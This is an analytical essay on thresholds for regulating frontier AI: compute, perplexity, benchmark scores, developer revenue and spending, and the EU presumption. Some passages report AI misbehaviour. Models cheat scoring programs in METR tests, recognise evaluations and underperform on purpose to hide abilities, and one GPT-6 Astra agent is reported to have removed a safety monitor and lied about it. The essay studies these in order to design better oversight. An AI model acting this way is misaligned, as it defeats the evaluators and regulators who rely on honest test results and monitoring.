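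Another of his principles would impose a waiting period on a model that is much more capable than its predecessors. The developer could not use the model to improve the next generation for 60 to 90 days, a period the agency could extend. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version on models that raise the state of the art, with an exception for safety and security research.

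A legislature would have to define "much more capable" carefully. Suppose the waiting period starts after a gain of 10 points on some index. A developer could make three successive models, each 4 points better than the last, and end up 12 points ahead without waiting. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a waiting period. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the outline would stop progress from speeding up dramatically.

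Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, their reason is that humans might be unable to control a system vastly beyond their understanding, even if its developers had aligned it perfectly.

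This threshold is also relative, but to people's abilities rather than to other models, so a rival's new model would not move it. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) explains that companies could raise the limits as safety methods earned more trust and people's own capabilities developed. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether humans can still monitor how the models work. Altman and Brockman leave open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, while Amodei would give an authority the power to block a model.

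### Perplexity as a common measure

OpenAI proposes to base the limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case eight days earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not trained on. If the model gave probability *p*₁ to the first token that actually came next, *p*₂ to the second and so on, the average loss over *N* tokens is:

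L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

*L* is the log-perplexity, so perplexity is *e*^*L* if the logarithms are natural. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. *L* is also the loss that scaling laws predict from compute, so this threshold would be based on the most immediate result of training instead of the compute used for it.

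The log-perplexity figures below are OpenAI's. The other two columns follow from them if its logarithms are natural.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further major abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

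*OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) quotes Pachocki's plan for common limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or software read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

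Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it falls when a developer finds a more efficient training method. Tenobrus of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, considers it much better than compute for this reason (comment in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*), but is unsure whether it is exactly the right measure for controlling the pace of development. Mowshowitz calls it a good candidate for one of several measures.

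Perplexity is harder to compare between companies. Pachocki acknowledges that developers use different training data and evaluation texts. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Developers also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one developer's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 225, the log-perplexities are 0.80 and 0.89. That gap is slightly larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the table, even though neither model is better.

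An authority could remove the token problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which gives 0.20 for both models. It could also measure every model on the same sealed collection of new text. But a developer that wanted to avoid crossing a limit would benefit from a worse score. If the sealed text were mostly computer code, the developer could leave much of the code out of early training and train the model on it after the measurement.

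The bigger gap is that chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki also concedes. A limit on perplexity alone would miss much of what reinforcement learning and long reasoning add, just as a compute threshold misses inference. A given perplexity also doesn't correspond to a known set of abilities. Pachocki writes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which values. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he admits that OpenAI doesn't know what will emerge between 0.68 and 0.70 and may not be testing for it. This supports using perplexity to decide when a developer must stop and run broader tests, but not treating any value as safe.

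### Whether a score can carry legal weight

A test score could decide a legal case only if two competent testers would get nearly the same result. Recent results for leading models show that testers' scores can differ widely.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Each score used a different harness, which is the software that passes the puzzles to the model, carries out its moves and manages what it remembers. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory. A law with a threshold of 80 per cent on this test would have applied to Astra based on the second score but not the first.

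The standard harness suits a relative threshold, which ranks models, because it tests every developer's model the same way. A threshold for danger should use the strongest harness that someone could realistically build, because an attacker has no reason to choose a weak one.

Scoring rules can make an even larger difference. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled human would need. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which in simplified form is:

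P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

*P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a human *t* hours, and *k* sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the chance is one half.

In June 2026 METR published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each based on a different way of scoring cheating. A model cheats if, for example, it exploits a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. The horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider the results robust, and it regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

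It isn't obvious whether a regulator should count a model's cheating on a test as a success or a failure. A model that cheated on a programming task hasn't shown that it can write the program, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its programming ability. But finding a way around the scoring software is a kind of hacking, so a cyber evaluator should not record it only as a failure. A rule would have to specify how to score cheating before the test begins, and require the evaluator to report cheated attempts separately.

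Some tests also contain wrong answers or faulty marking. Epoch AI's June 2026 edition of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. If a law had based its threshold on the earlier edition, the corrections could have changed which models met it without any change in the models.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. It examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A programmer who solved every problem correctly could fail all 82 and score less than 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises their scores. There is no reason to expect these two effects to cancel out.

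A short test has a wide margin of error even if its problems contain no mistakes. The most difficult tier of the corrected FrontierMath has 43 problems. If these are a random sample of all the problems its authors might have written, and a model solves 60 per cent of them, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 43), or about 7.5 percentage points. A 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from roughly 45 to 75 per cent, so a court couldn't safely conclude from that score that the model was below a threshold of 70 per cent. To reduce the margin to 3 points either way, the authority would need about 1,000 problems, which would be expensive if each took an expert several days to write.

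A rule can still rely on a test score if it specifies the edition of the test, the harness, the number of attempts and how cheating is treated. The authority should also be able to repeat the test. Developers would then have little basis for disputing the result of a model well above the threshold. For models within the margin of error, the authority could require more testing, since a single score is too weak a basis for blocking any model.

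### Late results, weak tests and models that recognise them

A developer gets the final capability test results only after paying for training, and its staff may already be using the model by then. Evaluators can test saved copies during training for an earlier warning. Amodei would require a risk assessment when a developer starts training a new frontier model and another when it begins internal use. Developers can also track perplexity throughout training, because they already measure loss. None of these methods reliably shows what a model can do before training begins, so compute is still the better first filter.

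Tests also become too easy. When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath's hardest tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected edition, as QbitAI reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A test can't be used to distinguish between the leading models once they all score close to 100 per cent.

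The authority can replace the tasks in a test as long as the threshold still marks the same level of capability. To set the new threshold, it could run the same ten models on both tests. If models that scored about 60 on the old test score about 35 on the new one, a legal threshold of 60 becomes 35. This works only while some models still score in the middle of the old scale, so the authority has to write the new test before nearly all models score near the top of the old one. Countries that shared their tests would have to switch together.

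Weak testing understates what a model can do. An evaluator may give it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, or test a version whose safeguards make it refuse. Chance matters as well. If a model fails a hacking task in all of *n* attempts, the highest success rate still consistent with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 20 failures the true rate could still be almost 14 per cent, and after 100 failures it could be 3 per cent. An attacker may try many more times than the evaluator. With a success rate of 1 per cent per attempt, 500 independent attempts would give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success.

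Independent evaluators can help, because a developer has little reason to search hard for abilities that would bring it new duties. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and to have access to non-public information, such as the model's internals and training process. They describe four levels of assurance and recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, for frontier developers in general. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach the second level soon, which would give auditors wider access and rely less on the company's own statements.

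They also recommend disclosing auditors' financial ties and finding new ways to pay them, since an auditor paid by the developer may test less rigorously. Limited access is also a problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's, but Mowshowitz says the companies have not fully delivered it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

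A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave more safely than it would in ordinary use, or deliberately do badly on a task that would reveal a dangerous ability. More time and better tools don't solve this, because the evaluator can measure only how the model behaves during the test. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are testing or training them, and current auditing methods to become less effective. The Vanguard USA reports a related case, in which OpenAI disclosed that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

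Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work, read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and examine its internal activity. They can also train a copy of the model on the task. A jump in its score would suggest that the model had been holding back. After release, the developer can compare the test results with what the model does for real users. These methods make it harder for a model to hide what it can do, but they don't rule it out. Brundage and colleagues define levels of assurance, of which only the highest would rule out significant deception by the company, and that level isn't yet feasible.

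Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, conclude that regulating models case by case can't work. According to Common Dreams, they argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, and that official approval could make dangerous development look respectable. Their argument is strong against a rule that clears a model because it failed to do something dangerous in a test, but much weaker against one that adds duties because the model succeeded. A model that really breaks into a system during a cyber test has shown that it can, even if the rest of the testing was flawed. A legislature could therefore use capability tests to extend the duty to report to models below the compute threshold, but not to exempt models above it that show little dangerous ability.

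## Thresholds based on the developer's size

Most recent American rules and bills use the developer's size, which is easier to establish than a model's abilities. They start with training compute and then add a test of the developer's revenue, its spending on AI or both, usually to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. But a company's income may have little to do with how dangerous its models are.

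The usual reason for basing a threshold on the developer's size is the cost of compliance. Suppose writing a safety framework, assessing risks and paying lawyers costs $5 million a year, whatever the size of the developer. That is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 25 per cent for one that takes in $20 million. Other American laws spare small businesses for the same reason. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the Fair Labor Standards Act, which exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from its record-keeping duties. The Federal Reserve uses a much higher threshold, supervising banks with at least $250 billion in assets more strictly than smaller ones.

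A company's models can also share a risk. Intruders who get into a developer's network may be able to copy every model on it, including small ones below any compute threshold. If one security programme protects all the models, an authority learns more by examining it once than by asking about each model separately.

Revenue is also more practical to use than training compute. Accountants already calculate it, and outside auditors check listed companies' accounts every year, while training compute figures get no comparable check.

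### The $500 million line in the state laws

California's SB 53 applies a compute threshold to the model and a revenue threshold to the company. A frontier developer, whose model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, must provide basic transparency and incident reports. Only a large frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also produce a risk framework and risk assessments and is subject to the civil penalty.

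According to the California State Assembly, legislators raised the figure from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold for the same reason. The $500 million figure therefore looks more like a compromise over who should bear the burden than an estimate of where danger begins.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two tests, 10^26 operations and $500 million. The duties differ somewhat by state. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* gives New York's deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days.

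The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, largely follows the states' definitions but adds a revenue threshold for "frontier developers". A company with a very large model but little revenue would apparently have no obligations as a frontier developer under the federal draft, whereas California's definition has no minimum revenue.

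The test uses the previous calendar year, so each company knows in January which tier it is in. But the test reacts slowly to growth. A developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, and it might have released several models by then.

Legislators in both California and New York tried thresholds based on the cost of computing before settling on revenue. California's vetoed SB 1047 combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the cost condition was a late amendment. Critics had warned that as computing got cheaper, the 10^26 threshold would come to cover far more than the leading models.

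The amendment would have worked roughly as intended. At the March 2024 prices that Clark used, 10^26 operations on H100 chips cost about $69 million before any allowance for faults. A developer would therefore have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million, or 2.9 × 10^26 if the price per chip-hour had halved. Under a cost test, the amount of compute needed to be covered rises as computing gets cheaper, without new legislation.

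The RAISE text that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 also used computing costs, with a threshold of $100 million. The later switch to revenue made the test easier to check, but it changed which developers have the heavier duties. A laboratory that spends investors' money on training and sells nothing would have met the cost test, but it isn't a large frontier developer under the revenue test unless its affiliates have high revenue.

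### Anthropic's proposal and the difference between "and" and "or"

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a test that would avoid this gap. A developer would be covered if it met both of these conditions:

- It develops AI models that require more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year in AI-derived revenue, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

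The compute threshold is a tenth of the states' threshold. The revenue threshold is the same dollar amount as theirs, but it counts only revenue from AI. This is fairer to a company with a large business outside AI, though it loses some of the convenience of using audited revenue. Suppose a software company adds a chatbot to an office package that 20 million people subscribe to for $30 a month. If it attributes $3 of each monthly fee to AI, its AI revenue is $720 million a year, which is over the threshold, but if it attributes $2, the total is $480 million, which is under. The wording also needs care, because Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarises the proposal, refers to "AI-related revenue", which could include money from selling chips or data centre space to AI companies.

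The main House bill sets both a revenue and a spending threshold, and a developer must meet both to count as large. Under the July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), every developer above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer must also, together with its affiliates, have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. For a very large one, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, all frontier developers would have to provide transparency and incident reports. Large ones would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit.

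Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording uses spending alone. It covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

Two hypothetical companies show how much these choices matter. Each has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, has no affiliates, and has finances that have not changed for three years. The first is a laboratory funded by investors, with revenue of $10 million a year and research spending of $1.4 billion a year. The second is a software company that earns $900 million a year from AI products and spends $300 million a year on AI research.

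| Size test | Laboratory | Software company |
|---|---|---|
| California: revenue over $500 million | No | Yes |
| Anthropic: AI revenue over $500 million or research over $1 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's figures joined by "and" | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act: both conditions for a large developer | No | No |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan: research over $1 billion | Yes | No |

Anthropic's test covers both companies, but changing its "or" to "and" would exempt them. The laboratory has spent $4.2 billion, but its revenue of $30 million over three years is too low to meet the FRONTIER Act's revenue condition. The software company doesn't meet the spending condition because it spent only $900 million over the same period. Both would still have to file the bill's basic reports, but neither would need an outside audit.

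The House's revenue condition is hard to defend. The threshold averages less than $17 million a year, so few companies able to spend $1 billion on AI would fall below it. Those that did would mostly be laboratories that keep their models to themselves, which outsiders have the fewest other ways of learning about. The bill's 36-month window is a better idea. Because officials would recalculate the totals every month, a fast-growing developer would enter the higher tier soon after its spending rose sharply, and one bad year wouldn't necessarily remove it.

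### David Sacks's objection to 10^25

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has attacked the 10^25 line at least twice. In October 2026, just after Politico reported on Anthropic's draft bill, he wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as adding that "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

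Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the proposed threshold was about a hundred times lower than the roughly 10^27 FLOP of the leading models. He argued that the cost of complying would fall on smaller companies and independent developers, and that established companies could absorb it more easily. EconoTimes paraphrases him and doesn't mention revenue or research spending.

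The objection depends on which text he had in mind. The June framework has the size conditions, but Anthropic's draft bill may not. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Anthony Cimino describes the bill as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language, but he also says that it doesn't include everything Anthropic wants. Baker Botts attributes the revenue and spending conditions to the framework and doesn't say whether the bill keeps them.

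If the bill had dropped its size thresholds, Sacks would be right about the burden. At Clark's 2024 prices, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million to $10 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Under the framework, that start-up would then have to publish a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator and run a security programme that could withstand spies. Those duties could easily cost as much as the training run.

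With these conditions, the objection mostly fails for small developers. If a start-up earns $30 million a year from AI and spends $60 million on research, the framework would not apply until one of those figures grew about seventeenfold, however much compute the start-up used. The effect on competition would also be the opposite of the one Sacks describes, because the established companies would bear the costs and their small rivals would not.

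His word "eventually" is harder to dismiss. As training gets cheaper, more companies will be able to afford 10^25 FLOP, and the size conditions will mostly determine which of them the rules cover. The revenue threshold rises only with inflation, and the research spending threshold may not rise at all, since Anthropic attaches its note about inflation to the revenue figure. A company with $100 million in AI revenue that grows by 50 per cent a year passes $500 million in four years. It would no longer be a small developer by then, but there could be many such companies, most of them well behind the frontier.

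A sharp revenue threshold also creates a problem for companies just below it. If the duties cost $15 million a year, a company with AI revenue of $495 million would lose money by taking on another $10 million of business that put it over the threshold. A legislature could reduce this problem by phasing in the duties, starting with the cheapest.

Sacks's comparison with 10^27 doesn't settle where the compute threshold should be. Developers of the leading closed models haven't published figures that would confirm the comparison. Even if it is correct, the size conditions could protect small companies just as well at 10^25 as at 10^26, and the lower threshold would cover more of the efficient models that large companies make.

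### The case for regulating the company itself

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the developer's characteristics to determine whether the law applies, which goes further than adding a size test to a compute threshold. They also want many of the duties to concern how the company works instead of what a particular model can do. They don't claim this should replace all rules on models and uses. Their proposal concerns the most advanced systems, which they expect to come from five to ten companies in the United States.

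Their best example of a model-based threshold going out of date is OpenAI's o1. OpenAI released the first version in September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It did much better than earlier models at mathematics and coding, largely because it reasoned at length before answering. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. If OpenAI had met a spending threshold, an entity-based law would have covered o1-mini without anyone counting operations.

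Basing the threshold on the developer's size also avoids some questions about derived models. Suppose a developer uses a model above the compute threshold to find a more efficient design, then uses that design to train an equally capable model below the threshold. Lawyers could dispute whether the new model should count because of where its design came from, but the answer makes no difference if the law covers the company.

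Some risks don't come from a model's properties. A foreign government might steal an important training method, an employee might sabotage the developer's safety systems, or the company might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent both. Models can also be more dangerous in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a powerful agent without secret knowledge of biology and a much weaker model from the same developer that has it. Testing each model separately would miss what they could do together.

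They compare AI developers with banks. American regulators approve medicines one at a time, which makes sense because a drug rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its procedures fail, so many financial rules apply to the institution. AI is more like banking because developers keep changing their models and safeguards after release, and attackers keep finding new ways around those safeguards.

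They also think an entity-based trigger would be easier for legislators to keep up to date, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than training methods do. A company can't escape a spending threshold by not testing for dangerous abilities, as it might under a capability threshold.

Most of these arguments are convincing about what a law should require, but they are weaker as reasons to drop compute as part of the trigger. A law can start with a compute threshold and still impose duties on the whole company, as the FRONTIER Act would by making large developers explain their cybersecurity and internal governance.

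A spending trigger also creates counting problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition includes work intended to produce models that can perform "a wide range of intellectual tasks". A company might spend $600 million that clearly fits this definition, and another $700 million on chips that train models at night and answer customers' questions during the day. If it assigns half the cost of the chips to research, its total is $950 million and it is exempt. If it assigns 60 per cent, its total is $1.02 billion and it is covered. But these disputes would involve invoices and payroll records, which accountants know how to audit, and would affect only companies near the threshold.

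### The California Report's advice

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published a few months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, advises against using general measures of company size. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built an influential model despite being small. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may also look small by ordinary business measures such as headcount. A general size test could also cover huge companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

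This criticism is aimed at "customary" measures that don't reflect how the AI industry works. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal uses AI research spending, so the objection about companies in other industries doesn't apply to it. The DeepSeek problem still does, because a developer that finds a cheap way to train a powerful model may never spend $1 billion a year. The state laws partly avoid both problems. Their compute condition excludes companies that are merely trying out AI, and a small developer above 10^26 operations still has the basic duties.

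The California Report is almost as sceptical of training compute. Besides the familiar problems of efficiency, distillation and longer reasoning, it objects that compute does not reflect how widely people use a model, and that typical amounts differ greatly between models for text, images and other kinds of data. It concludes that no legislature should use compute alone, and that compute may work best as an easy first filter.

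It recommends starting with the rule's purpose when choosing a measure. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can use revenue or the number of employees. One worried about misuse can use the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and one worried about widespread disruption can count users. The EU's AI Act already includes the number of users among its criteria for designating a model, with a figure of 10,000 registered business users.

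The legislature should then check when the figure becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. The California Report illustrates the need for verification with an earlier AI rule in New York, which let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered. Many did nothing to comply, and outsiders couldn't easily show that they should have.

By these standards, revenue is a good measure of whether a developer can afford to comply with a duty, but it doesn't reliably show which developers need one. That supports using revenue to decide how much paperwork a developer owes, as California does, but not to decide whether anyone examines the model at all.

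### Small companies, affiliates and companies outside AI

A company with forty employees and $15 million in revenue could use 5 × 10^24 operations to train a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in banking software. None of the tests in the state laws, the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's proposal would cover the company.

Anthropic's framework suggests that legislators may later want a threshold based on capabilities, since dangerous models may come to need less compute. But if that threshold only replaced the 10^25 compute threshold, the company in the example would remain exempt because of its size. To cover that company, the law would have to apply to any developer whose model showed a listed dangerous ability, regardless of size, as well as to any developer that met the compute and size tests. The government could pay to test small developers' models so that the requirement didn't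 bankrupt them.

Conversely, a group with $20 billion in revenue could look small by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary that sells nothing. The three state laws prevent this by counting the whole group's revenue. Anthropic's proposed test doesn't mention affiliates, so a legislature that adopted it would need to add them. Otherwise, a group could train its models in one company and book its AI revenue in another.

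The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates, but it defines them as companies that control one another, or share an owner, "through an intermediary". Read literally, the definition excludes a parent that owns its laboratory directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, and adding the words "directly or" would correct it. The definition would still be narrow, because it depends on control. A cloud company could supply most of a laboratory's chips and take a large share of its income without controlling it, and none of the cloud company's revenue would count.

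A test based on revenue alone would needlessly cover large companies without a leading model, such as a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue that trains a model with 2 × 10^24 operations to forecast demand. But every test in the table above except Ball and Ramakrishnan's belongs to a rule that also has a compute threshold, and their sample requires $1 billion of spending on general-purpose AI.

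If the chain trained a general chatbot with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, it would count as a large frontier developer in California even if the chatbot was two years behind the best models. The chain could afford to comply, and a company new to AI might well have weaker security than an established laboratory. Anthropic's proposal would exempt it unless the chatbot earned $500 million or the chain spent $1 billion a year on AI research. California's broader coverage seems better for requiring a basic report on the model and its safeguards. But the chain could reasonably argue that an authority should look at what the chatbot can do before requiring repeated outside evaluation.

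## Keeping a threshold current

A fixed compute threshold gradually comes to cover different models. Developers use more compute every year, so a threshold that once covered only the largest models comes to cover ordinary ones. Training methods also improve, so a model just below the threshold today can do more than one just below it could two years ago. Governments can update the threshold, but they first have to decide what to keep constant, such as covering only the largest models or covering models above a certain level of capability.

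A legislature that wants to cover only the few largest models has to raise the threshold as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts that growth at 4.6-fold a year, so a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to rise to about 2.1 × 10^27 in two years. To cover every model with a particular ability, the legislature would have to lower the threshold instead. If the compute needed for that ability falls threefold a year, the same 10^26 threshold would have to drop to about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, making it about 190 times lower than the threshold for covering only the largest models.

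Critics sometimes ask for a threshold to be both lowered and raised. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that California's fixed compute threshold will miss new models that are as powerful as older ones but took less compute, and will still flag old, inefficient models. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the efficient models but also more of the inefficient ones, and raising it would exclude more of both.

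### How many models the thresholds will cover

Epoch AI forecasts the number of covered models in three steps. First, it projects the size of each year's largest training run from hardware spending, computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. Second, it projects how many notable models developers will release. A model is notable if, for example, it set a new record, cost a lot to train or attracted many users or citations. Epoch AI assigns these models smaller amounts of compute than the largest run, distributed roughly as they have been since 2010. Third, it counts the models above each threshold.

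The forecast has three scenarios, which differ in spending, the number of models and how closely they cluster near the largest run:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
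| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI tested the method on past data and found it fairly effective even five years ahead. The forecast still depends heavily on how training compute is distributed among models below the largest run. That distribution has varied so much from year to year that choosing a different year can change the forecast by up to a factor of two.

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* also projects how model releases will be distributed by training compute, and counts those above each threshold. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, both with 90 per cent confidence. Epoch AI's median forecast of about 80 models above 10^26 by 2028 is near the middle of the second range. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used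 separate data.

Epoch AI also keeps a list of actual models, with entries up to about mid-2025. It contains 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and the researchers could not confidently rule out another 22. To reach Kumar and Manning's range by the end of 2028, the total of 33 would have to grow by 38 to 89 per cent a year.

Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative and thinks the true total could be as low as 5 × 10^25.

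Later counts are vaguer. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above 10^26. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, from July 2026, puts the number at "only a handful". If these counts are right, the total was below Epoch AI's median forecast of 10 models by the start of 2026 and closer to its conservative forecast. But outsiders could easily have missed several models. When Epoch AI has to estimate compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Nobody has published a reliable count for late 2026.

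The totals also depend on what counts as a model. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counted such versions separately would have a longer list. Counting only notable models also lowers the totals, mostly at thresholds well below the frontier. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them were notable.

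### Thresholds that follow the largest training run

A legislature could avoid a growing list of covered models by defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. The rule might cover every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, so a largest run of 10^27 operations would set the threshold at 10^26. Kumar and Manning forecast that this definition would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, while the number of new models above a fixed threshold would rise each year.

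Epoch AI's scenarios suggest that the number could be much less stable. In the median scenario, 11 notable models released in 2030 are within a factor of ten of that year's largest training run. The count falls to 3 if one or two companies pull far ahead, and rises to 56 if investors fund many developers at the frontier. A relative threshold therefore protects an authority from general growth in compute, but not from an increase in the number of leading companies.

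A single training run can also raise the threshold sharply. Before xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the largest estimate on Epoch AI's list was 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. A factor-of-ten rule would have put the threshold at 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and Grok-3 would have immediately raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B would no longer have been covered, because Epoch AI's estimates for them range from 2.1 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^25.

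Those models did not change when xAI released a larger one. OpenAI's customers were still using GPT-4o, and anyone who had found a way around its safeguards could still use that method. If GPT-4o had been the only reason OpenAI owed incident reports, xAI's decision to release a larger model would have ended that duty.

At 4.6-fold growth a year, even the largest model in the world would no longer be covered after about eighteen months. A legislature could prevent this by keeping a model covered for as long as its developer offers it, but the rule would then treat old and new models differently. Suppose the largest run in January 2027 takes 5 × 10^26 operations, so that a model trained with 10^26 is covered. A year later, the largest run takes 2.3 × 10^27 and the threshold is 2.3 × 10^26. A new model trained with 10^26 operations is now exempt, while the old model's developer still has to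 report, even though better methods probably make the new model more capable.

As with a threshold based on rivals' test scores, an authority would have to publish the current number. It would have to do so well in advance, because a company starting a three-month run needs to know which threshold will apply at the end.

### The European presumption and how to contest it

The EU's AI Act combines a fixed compute threshold with a relative test of capability. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

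Article 52 lets a provider argue, when it notifies the European Commission, that its model exceptionally does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the upper tier. A provider can't avoid the tier by failing to notify the Commission, because the Commission can also designate models it discovers on its own.

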